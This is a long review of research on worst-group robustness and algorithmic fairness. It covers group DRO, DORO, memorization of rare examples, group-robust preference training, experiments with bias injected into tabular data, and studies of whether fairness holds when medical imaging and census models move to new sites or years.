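Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two simpler methods. One samples every group equally often during training. The other discards data until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained a model five times with each combination. They added CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones. Mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can be a misleading clue in this task. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

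| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data was on average 0.9 points more accurate and about seven times faster. ERM did much better than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments (85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%), so part of group DRO's original advantage probably came from a poorly tuned baseline.

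Knowing the groups mattered more for selecting a model than for training it. All these methods, including ERM, used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO.

Last-layer retraining is an alternative that takes less computation. An engineer trains a network with ERM, then discards its final layer and trains a new one on held-out data. The best-known version uses held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Some researchers found gains even without equal groups, which was hard to explain. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, in both the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining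 helped substantially only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original training data, so its success also comes mainly from rebalancing.

Retraining the last layer can help only if the rest of the network has already learned the right features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-off group but still leaves the network susceptible to misleading clues.

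*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a wider comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found improvements for some kinds of sub-population shift but not others. It also found that raising worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse.

The benchmarks have changed little since. *ProME* (2026) still uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments and compares its method with group DRO. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among methods that don't use group labels for the training data is 91.0%, slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019. The main progress is that the newer methods need group labels only for a small validation set.

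High scores on these tests also depend on the data within each group staying the same, as do Maity and colleagues' theorems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), by three of the same researchers, changed the make-up of the minority groups between training and testing, for example by changing which species of bird they contained. Most existing methods then lost worst-group accuracy.

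### Rare examples and wrong labels look alike

A model has a high loss on an example if the example is unusual or if its label is wrong. Methods that give more weight to examples with high losses therefore also give more weight to mislabeled examples.

In an invented two-class dataset of 10,000 examples, 200 belong to a rare sub-population, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The model gives the true class a probability of 90% on common examples and 30% on rare ones. With cross-entropy, a wrongly labelled common example has a loss of 2.30, and a correctly labelled rare one has a loss of 1.20. Training that concentrates on the 500 examples with the highest loss would therefore focus on 490 mislabelled common examples and only 10 correctly labelled rare ones.

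*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. Two versions of DRO trained without group labels were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training records that ERM fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

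DORO, an outlier-robust form of DRO, ignores the small share of examples, ε, with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the invented dataset, ignoring the worst 5% removes all 490 mislabelled common examples, and 180 correctly labelled rare ones then have the highest losses. The table compares the chi-squared version of DRO with the corresponding version of DORO. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

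| Dataset | ERM | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than DRO on all three datasets, though the differences on CelebA and CivilComments are within the margin of error. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 points on CelebA, although Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improved it. They chose ε for its effect on worst-group accuracy in validation data with group labels, so an engineer without those labels couldn't choose it the same way.

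These experiments also contain some direct evidence of levelling down. Another version of DRO, which trains on a fixed share of examples, those with the highest losses, had an average accuracy of 68.5% on COMPAS and a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%. Both were lower than with ERM, while the gap between them shrank from 0.5 to 0.3 points. On CelebA, the same version narrowed the gap by about 25 points, half through better results for the worst-off group and half through a lower average. Zhai and colleagues didn't set out to measure levelling down, and the COMPAS differences are small.

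DORO treats the examples with the highest losses as mistakes. Suppose the model in the invented example gives the true class only a 5% chance on rare examples, so that their loss is 3.00, higher than that of the mislabelled common examples. Ignoring the worst 5% would then remove all 190 correctly labelled rare examples and leave 180 mislabelled common ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

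### Why discarding rare examples can be costly

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that losing a few odd examples can reduce accuracy considerably. He models data as a mixture of many sub-populations, a few common and most rare. The algorithm can't predict well on some of these sub-populations until it has seen an example from them.

In a dataset of n examples, some sub-populations appear exactly once. Such an example may come from a sub-population so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, so learning its label is useless. Or it may come from one with a frequency of around 1/n, which is likely to appear again in a test set of similar size. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm has to fit the useless examples in order to benefit from the useful ones.

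Feldman's theorem gives the cost of leaving one of these examples unfitted. When all labels are correct, it equals the average frequency of a sub-population, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α here is the frequency of a sub-population and E is the average over the possible frequencies. As an example, he takes 50,000 sub-populations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their sub-population, and failing to fit one of them adds about 0.47/n to the error. Failing to fit any of them adds about 7 percentage points in total.

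Even when some labels are wrong, the algorithm should fit a rare example if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, although it will then fit some wrong labels. The error added by not fitting the example is proportional to the gap in probability between the recorded label and the next most likely one. With two equally likely classes and 20% of labels wrong, those probabilities are 80% and 20%, so the gap is 60 points and the added error is 60% of what it would be with no wrong labels. When a sub-population has many examples, the right label can be learned from the other examples, and fitting a wrong one can do harm.

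In later experiments, Feldman and Zhang found that networks had memorized a mix of mislabelled images and correct but unusual ones. Removing the memorized images from the training data significantly reduced test accuracy. *SoK* (2023), a review of this research, notes that researchers can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one by its influence on its own prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorization may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorized, which may be a further benefit.

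Sagawa and colleagues found that small groups benefit when a network can't memorize its training data. Waterbirds on land resemble waterbirds on water, so a network can learn to recognize them from those examples. The finding therefore need not contradict Feldman's argument, which concerns sub-populations about which the rest of the data provide little information. Strong regularization could harm those sub-populations, even with group DRO.

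### Worst-group training on noisy labels

Wrong class labels remain a problem even when group labels are available. Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy on clean test data. They compared group DRO, their own method POTER, and KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using similar examples before retraining the last layer.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
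|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

The group sizes may explain why group DRO does so badly. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. If the engineer forms groups from the recorded labels and 30% of these are wrong, the group recorded as "waterbirds on land" has about 1,089 members, and 96% of them are really landbirds. The group recorded as "landbirds on land" contains almost the same kind of pictures with the opposite label. A model can't do well on both groups, so its accuracy on the worse-off one can't be much better than guessing, which would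 explain the result of about 52%.

POTER weights training images by their similarity to correctly labelled validation images, mostly from the minority groups, rather than by their loss. An image gets more weight if it resembles validation images with the same label. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird therefore gets little weight, because it doesn't look like the validation waterbirds, while an unusual but correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a lot.

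Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups of Waterbirds. KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of these labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. At 60%, most of a minority image's neighbours from its own group also have wrong labels. POTER still reached 78.3% at that level. But POTER had a trustworthy reference set, which group DRO used only for choosing settings, so the comparison partly measures the value of clean data.

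*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) supports this interpretation. Its method also learns weights from a small, carefully labelled set with known groups. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the other held-out data were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set.

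Mistakes in group membership have received less attention. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) assigned random groups to some training examples without changing their class, and found that its method's worst-group accuracy stayed high when fewer than 10% of all training examples were affected.

Deliberate mislabelling is harder to handle. An adversary who ruins a small group's data can control the whole objective, as in Blum and colleagues' worst case. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) argues that defences against such attacks may conflict with methods for group robustness. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with a guarantee against adversarial labels, but only for a single artificial neuron.

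### Preference training for language models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to earn a high average reward, which favours the majority's tastes. MaxMin-RLHF instead fits a separate reward model for each group of users and maximizes the lowest group's reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether this protects a very small minority, whose reward model must be fitted to few choices. It proposes learning features that the groups share.

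Group-robust direct preference optimization trains on choices between answers without a separate reward model and, like group DRO, gives more weight to groups with high loss. According to *RLHF* (2025), a survey, this narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% on a test of opinions, without changing the average rate at which people preferred the model's answers. The unchanged average is encouraging, but the smaller gap doesn't show how much the worst-served group gained.

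Maximizing the worst result may also be the wrong goal if some preferences are hard for any model to satisfy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related argument about uncertain reward models. It replaces worst-case reward with worst-case regret, which is how far a model falls short of the best result possible under a given reward. Applied to groups, this would keep a group whose loss no model can reduce from dominating training.

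## Experiments with bias added to tabular data on purpose

Very few datasets contain both the wrong labels and the right ones, so researchers testing the recovery theorems usually create the faults themselves. They take a table of records whose labels they treat as correct and set part of it aside for testing. In the rest, they flip labels or delete records in one group. They then train classifiers on the damaged part, with and without a fairness method, and score them on the untouched part. Some also train a classifier on undamaged data to see how much the damage reduces accuracy.

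Because the researchers add the bias themselves, they know what caused any change in the results. But their findings apply only to the kinds of bias they chose, and most of them chose errors that occur at random within a group and label, as the theorems assume. The findings also depend on the original labels being correct. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS records cover one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and count people as reoffending only if the police caught them within two years. If policing there was uneven, a method that restores the original labels also restores the effects of that policing. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software for such experiments and recommends synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset.

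### Demographic parity with wrong labels and missing people

Wick and colleagues used simulated data, in which the true labels had no relation to the group, and COMPAS, in which they did. For COMPAS they therefore made a second test set by removing records until both groups had the same share of positives. (Maity and colleagues later rebalanced COMPAS too, for a different theorem.) They compared ordinary training with three methods that aim at demographic parity:

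- A penalty on the squared gap in average predictions, computed on the training data.
- Reweighing, which gives each record the weight P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group) before training, so that label and group are unrelated in the weighted data.
- The same penalty, computed on a separate unlabelled sample that represents the population properly.

They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. When wrong labels were the only fault, the fairer classifiers' advantage on the correct labels grew with the amount of label bias. The exception noted earlier, where parity at first lowered accuracy, was COMPAS with its original mix.

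Selection bias caused more trouble. Wick and colleagues kept the label bias at 20% and made positives increasingly rare in the protected group's training data. The first two methods overcorrected in favour of the protected group and lost accuracy as a result. The third method stayed close to parity and kept its accuracy at every level of selection bias.

According to *How to be fair?*, the difference arises because people missing from the data distort the measured gap in acceptance rates, while wrong labels do not. In the earlier example with two thirds of B's positives missing, the best rules accept 50% of A's records and 42% of B's, so a penalty that closes this gap pushes the classifier away from those rules. An engineer can avoid this by measuring the gap on a representative sample, which needs no labels and is often cheap to collect. The method still assumes that the right classifier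 accepts both groups equally often.

That assumption partly determines the experiment's result. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a classifier that guesses randomly is also fair, so enforcing fairness doesn't automatically raise accuracy. The conference reviewers accepted their paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its experiments.

### Equalized odds with limited data

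Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem needs. They simulated people with three features and gave each group its own linear rule. Group B made up 20% of the population, and 40% of all labels disagreed with the best rule. They deleted a growing share of group B's positive examples and trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds. They measured how often its predictions matched the best classifier's on undamaged test data. These settings satisfy the recovery conditions at every level of deletion, so with unlimited data the match should be perfect.

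| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positives deleted, the constrained classifier agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of group B. This isn't surprising, because an average training set then contained about three positives from B.

With 3,000 examples, ERM was closer to the best classifier than constrained training when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. Akpinar and colleagues see this as a limit on the theorem's practical value, because many real datasets are small and only mildly biased. But the theorem doesn't imply a gain when bias is that mild. If 40% of labels disagree with the best rule, ERM with unlimited data and a free choice of rules fails to find that rule only when more than a third of B's positives are missing. With 10% disagreement,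 the threshold rises to eight ninths. Logistic regression departs somewhat from this ideal, since with 30,000 examples the constrained model was closer to the best one at almost every level of deletion.

The researchers then varied the share of each group that the best rule accepts, using 30,000 training examples and deleting 40% of B's positives. When the best rule accepted 80% of A and 50% of B, the constrained classifier agreed with it on only 42% of group B, which is worse than random guessing. The best rule has true positive rates of 86% in A and 60% in B, so it violates equalized odds. This confirms that recovery depends on equal base rates, but much of the damage comes from the noisy labels. If only 10% of labels disagreed with the best rule, its true positive rates would be 97% and 90%, and the constraint would distort the classifier much less.

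Three other kinds of damage also reduced the agreement:

- *Deleting members of B regardless of label.* Agreement in B stayed above 90% with smaller deletions but fell to 69% when 99% of the group was gone, which left about 60 people.
- *Different noise in the two groups.* Agreement in B fell as its share of wrong labels moved away from A's 40%, even when B's labels were the cleaner ones. The best classifier then looks more accurate in B than in A, so it fails the constraint.
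- *Erasing a feature in B.* Agreement stayed above 95% for most amounts but fell to 63.5% when the feature was missing for everyone in the group. The best rule that uses only the other two features would agree with the full rule 63% of the time, so the constraint did no harm here. The information was simply gone.

The noise experiment doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's result on wrong labels, which concerns equal opportunity and a different kind of label error.

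### Methods that act before, during and after training

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran a much broader comparison. They used Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a synthetic dataset and Bank Marketing, whose 41,000 records show which customers took out a term deposit. In the training data, they kept 10% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positives and, independently, 10% to 100% of its negatives, for a total of 100 combinations. In ten further settings, they relabelled 0% to 90% of the group's positives as negative. They repeated everything five times and tested on the original data.

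They mainly asked whether a method is stable, meaning that its error and unfairness change little as the bias grows. The table shows the clearest results.

| Acts | Method | Behaviour as the bias grew |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing | Stable |
| Before training | Adaptive reweighing, which keeps adjusting the weights | Stable, and fairer than plain reweighing |
| During training | Exponentiated gradient, the randomized method of Agarwal and colleagues | Stable, and fairer than plain reweighing |
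| During training | Grid search, its deterministic version | Very unstable |
| During training | Prejudice remover, a penalty method | Unstable |
| After training | Separate cut-offs for equalized odds | Stable fairness, except on German credit |

Whether a method acts before, during or after training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will cope with biased data. Exponentiated gradient and grid search solve the same constrained problem during training, but exponentiated gradient was among the most stable methods and grid search among the least. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomization may help when data are biased.

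A stable method needn't be more accurate than ERM. Plain logistic regression was itself fairly stable, and it was often fairer than several of the fairness methods. The models without a constraint also often had one of the three lowest average error rates. This large study therefore gives little evidence that fairness methods generally raise accuracy, even though its authors added exactly the kinds of bias that the recovery theorem covers. The original labels probably explain part of this. On COMPAS, for instance, the groups' recorded base rates differ, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. The paper also presents its results mainly as plots and averages over all settings, which may hide gains at particular levels of bias.

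Sharma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why reweighing is stable. They prove that with enough data its error is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible error, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. If all four combinations are equally common, the factor is 16, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative when the best classifier errs on more than about 6% of cases. If the smallest combination is a tenth the size of the largest, the factor is 16,000.

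A simpler explanation is that reweighing gives every group the overall share of positives, and deleting people from a small group barely changes that share. In the example with two thirds of B's positives missing, only 25% of B's records are positive. Reweighing raises this to 45%, compared with 50% if nobody were missing. But if the groups' true rates differ, reweighing also moves the data towards a false equality at every level of bias.

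The evidence on reweighing is otherwise contradictory. *How to be fair?* shows that reweighing exactly undoes selective deletion if the recorded data have the right overall share of positives, and predicts that it will fail on wrong labels. The paper finds this pattern in Wick and colleagues' plots, but Wick and colleagues report that reweighing overcorrected under selection bias, in data that also had 20% label bias. Sharma and colleagues found reweighing stable under both kinds of bias.

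*How to be fair?* simulated groups with equal base rates and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees. Reweighing did poorly when labels were wrong, as the researchers expected, but also when people were missing, which they couldn't explain. They suspect that random forests respond less to the weights than other models do. The best method for wrong labels was adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output. It did badly when people were missing, for the same reason as Wick and colleagues' penalty.

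Akpinar and colleagues compared constrained training with a method that adjusts each group's cut-off after training. The two performed about equally well when the theorem's assumptions held. When the assumptions failed, their results differed because constrained training could allow a small violation of equalized odds in return for better accuracy. This flexibility can help when the constraint is wrong for the data. With an erased feature, for example, constrained training stayed closer to the best classifier.

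### Bias that depends on the person

In most of these experiments, a brilliant candidate and a borderline one from the same group are equally likely to get a wrong label. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, use a more realistic process. They start from real datasets with little discrimination in which a numerical score, such as an exam mark, determines the label. To create label bias, they calculate

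biased score = score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise,

where the subtraction applies only to the disadvantaged group, and then apply the pass mark again. If marks run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, everyone in that group loses two marks. Leaving the noise aside, only people who had barely passed now fail.

This breaks an assumption behind the equal opportunity theorem. The disadvantaged group's remaining positives are its clearest cases, so a good classifier will find a larger share of them than of the other group's positives. It will therefore fail the equal opportunity constraint on the biased records, a problem that demographic parity doesn't have.

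Legast and colleagues also simulate selection bias in several ways. In one, they delete members of the disadvantaged group at random. In another, which they call self-selection, members with low scores are more likely to be missing, perhaps because they never applied. Those who remain then have higher scores on average than the whole group. Enforcing demographic parity on these records would hold the group back, the opposite of its effect in Wick and colleagues' experiment, where positives were missing.

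Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, or between group and individual fairness, when they tested on data without the added bias. This is partly because they chose datasets with little discrimination in the original labels, so accurate predictions already come close to treating the groups equally. The finding is still a warning about ordinary benchmarks, because testing the same models on biased data gave misleading results. Which methods worked best depended on the type of bias.

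An engineer with real data doesn't know which of these processes produced it, but can sometimes rule one out. *How to be fair?* gives an example with 63 men, of whom 71% have positive labels, and 37 women, of whom 27% do. Suppose that men and women truly have equal rates and that random mislabelling caused the difference:

- All the men with doctorates are positive and all those with only a bachelor's degree are negative. Random errors would have left exceptions, so the men's true rate must be 71%.
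- All the women with only a bachelor's degree are negative, so no negative women received positive labels.
- Two thirds of the women with doctorates are positive, so at most a third of the truly positive women lost their labels. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41%.

The two rates can't be equal, so demographic parity would be the wrong correction. The data do fit another explanation, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be positive and a third of the positive women have wrong labels. But this reasoning requires exact probabilities, and the example includes only nine women with doctorates, so chance alone could produce quite different shares.

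### Two sets of labels for the same people

In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) collected people's guesses about students' exam results, so the errors came from people rather than being added artificially. Defrance and colleagues later used these guesses. According to *ProbLog4Fairness*, Lenders and Calders primed the participants to be biased against male students.

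A longer paper on the dataset, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), reports that fairness methods that do well in the usual kind of test do not necessarily do well when tested against the exam results. Defrance and colleagues' comparison on the same records, described earlier, and *ProbLog4Fairness* both agree with this. The method in *ProbLog4Fairness* had a higher F1 score on the exam results than the other fairness methods, but those methods looked better when the researchers tested on the biased guesses.

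People made these errors, so they probably resemble a prejudiced manager's errors more than randomly flipped labels do. They also include mistakes that have nothing to do with prejudice, because a short description of a student can't include everything that affects an exam result. A fairness constraint can correct only the part of the error that differs between groups. The exam results are a reasonable standard only if the exam itself was fair, which *ProbLog4Fairness* deliberately does not examine.

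### Whether constraints met in training hold on new data

All these methods enforce fairness on the training sample, so it may not hold exactly for new people from the same population, who will differ by chance. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They used 17,917 US census records from Oklahoma, without adding bias, and trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks' average loss had to be nearly equal for white and non-white people.

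The table shows averages over ten runs. The last two columns measure the departure from equalized odds, which is zero when the rates are equal.

| Training method | Error, training | Error, test | Departure, training | Departure, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.6% | 20.9% | 0.124 | 0.155 |
| Fairness penalty | 19.0% | 21.1% | 0.128 | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 19.1% | 21.2% | 0.139 | 0.168 |
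| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 20.8% | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 21.0% | 24.4% | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Stochastic ghost | 23.0% | 23.9% | 0.103 | 0.123 |

The last four methods enforce the constraint directly, using different optimization algorithms. Every method was less fair on the test data than in training, though three of the four still came closer to equalized odds than the unconstrained network did. The two Lagrangian methods, which penalize each violation, met the loss constraint in training but missed it slightly on the test data.

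The switching method kept the groups' losses closest together during training, but it violated equalized odds at least as much as training with no constraint did. Enforcing risk parity therefore doesn't guarantee other kinds of fairness.

In a second experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues divided people in records from Virginia into five groups by marital status. A network trained with a fairness penalty met the limit for all five groups in the training data, but eventually exceeded it for divorced people in the test data. The methods that enforced the constraint directly did about as well as the penalty overall and were less sensitive to their settings.

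Every fairness method in the table also had a higher test error than ordinary training, by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Because the test records would share any bias in the training records, the experiment can't show whether ordinary training was more accurate partly because it reproduced such a bias.

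## Observations of models moved to new places and years

Most of the experiments so far deliberately changed one thing and held the rest constant. Makar and D'Amour's pneumonia test varied only the association between disease and sex, and benchmarks such as Waterbirds mainly change the mix of groups. When a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere, its patients, diseases, equipment and record-keeping may all differ from those at the original site. A fairness constraint might make the model more accurate at the new hospital than it would be without the constraint. Whether the model stays as fair as it was in training is a separate question, which researchers have studied much more than the effect on accuracy.

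### What changes when a model moves

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, designed a test that shows which parts of the data differ between two places. The engineer first draws a causal diagram, in which, for example, age and sex affect which skin conditions people have, and all three affect the photograph. For each variable, the engineer then reweights both datasets so that the variable's causes match, and checks whether the variable still differs. If a condition is still more common in one place among people of the same age and sex, something about the place itself affects the diagnoses.

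What changes between two places determines which kinds of fairness should carry over. A model's gap in equalized odds stays the same if people with the same group and label have the same distribution of features in both places. Its gap in demographic parity stays the same if each group as a whole has the same distribution of features in both places.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the test to a network that sorts skin photographs into 26 conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US cases and 12.86 points on Colombian ones.

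Everything in the diagram had changed except the sex ratio. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 categories differed in frequency after matching for age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same diagnoses. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. Neither condition for fairness transfer holds under such a shift.

A move within one hospital can also be a compound shift. Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on 80% of a set of 17,641 patients from general units, then tested it on a separate tenth of that set and on patients from the same hospital's cardiac units, which had 10,442. Patients' ages, earlier illnesses and treatments differed between the two kinds of unit, probably because the reason for admission, which the model did not have, influences all of them. The largest accuracy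 gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. Monitoring only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

The test is better at finding changes than at ruling them out, because it may miss a real difference when the sample is small. The result also depends on the diagram, which the engineer has to assume.

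### Whether fairness survives the move

Schrouff and colleagues also adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same correction made the model less fair, raising the departure from equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16 and widening the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A likely reason is that the correction compensated for the general units' pattern of errors, which the cardiac units did not share.

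In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built census datasets for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018, which made it possible to study many moves rather than one. They wanted to replace the Adult income data, on which many of the experiments described earlier rely. The task in Adult is to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, when only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be very accurate for both groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more. Constraints that reduce accuracy only slightly on Adult may therefore reduce it more on other data.

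They then trained income classifiers on data from one state, adjusted the cut-offs to give racial groups equal acceptance rates, and tested the adjusted classifiers in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates both varied widely, and a model with equal rates in its training state could have unequal rates elsewhere. When models were trained and tested in the same state, the adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and nearly five in others.

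In the largest study of this kind, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks and four demographic attributes, and the training methods included ERM, group DRO and adversarial methods that hide a patient's group from the network. Several of these methods closed large gaps between groups on the Boston data. With ERM, for example, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some of the other methods removed this difference with little loss of overall performance.

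Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five X-ray collections from other places, including Spain and Vietnam. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere. It was 0.98 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. The correlation was negative in five cases and weakly positive in three. In the other eight, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well, so the result is better than the paper's statement that local fairness "does not transfer" suggests, although a developer can't know in advance which case applies.

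They also split the gap at a new site into two parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + (change in the first group's error − change in the second group's error).

One neural network, trained on X-rays from California to recognize healthy patients, wrongly labeled sick women and sick men as healthy about equally often in California. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Equalizing the rates in California could not have prevented this gap, because they were already nearly equal there.

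The problem persists in models that can diagnose diseases they were not specifically trained on. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one such model on five X-ray collections from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its disparities were larger than those of radiologists.

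### Hiding the patient's group

Yang and colleagues tested ways to choose a network using only data from the original setting. Choosing the network with the smallest fairness gap worked less well than choosing the one whose internal representation revealed least about the patient's group. Adversarial training, which tries to remove that information, gave the smallest fairness gaps in new settings on average. They compared these choices over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, and report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷. The test they used can't produce a value that small from 42 cases. They apparently treated 1,000 random resamples of the same cases as new evidence, so the advantage is much less certain than the p-values suggest.

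There is also a theoretical objection to hiding the group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, distinguish two ways of doing it. Predictions satisfy demographic parity if the representation has the same distribution in every group overall, and equalized odds if it has the same distribution only among people with the same label. When a disease is more common in one group, the first method forces unequal error rates. As with the constraints themselves, only the second is sure to hold when disease rates alone change.

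In Parikh and colleagues' experiments on Adult, removing group information overall widened the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Removing it within each label narrowed the gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they should, and suggested that this failure explains the good results in earlier studies. This failure could also explain Yang and colleagues' finding, but Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at a new site.

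### The same place in later years

Fairness seems to last longer when a model is used in the place its training data came from. Ding and colleagues trained income classifiers on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. With or without a fairness method, accuracy declined slightly and the gap in acceptance rates between racial groups hardly changed.

They don't explain why, but the measure may be part of the reason. Calculating an acceptance rate requires no labels, so a fixed model's rates can change only if people's features do. A country's mix of ages, education and jobs changes little in four years, but differs more between states. Accuracy also depends on how those features relate to income, and that relationship can change as rising wages push more people above the fixed $50,000 threshold.

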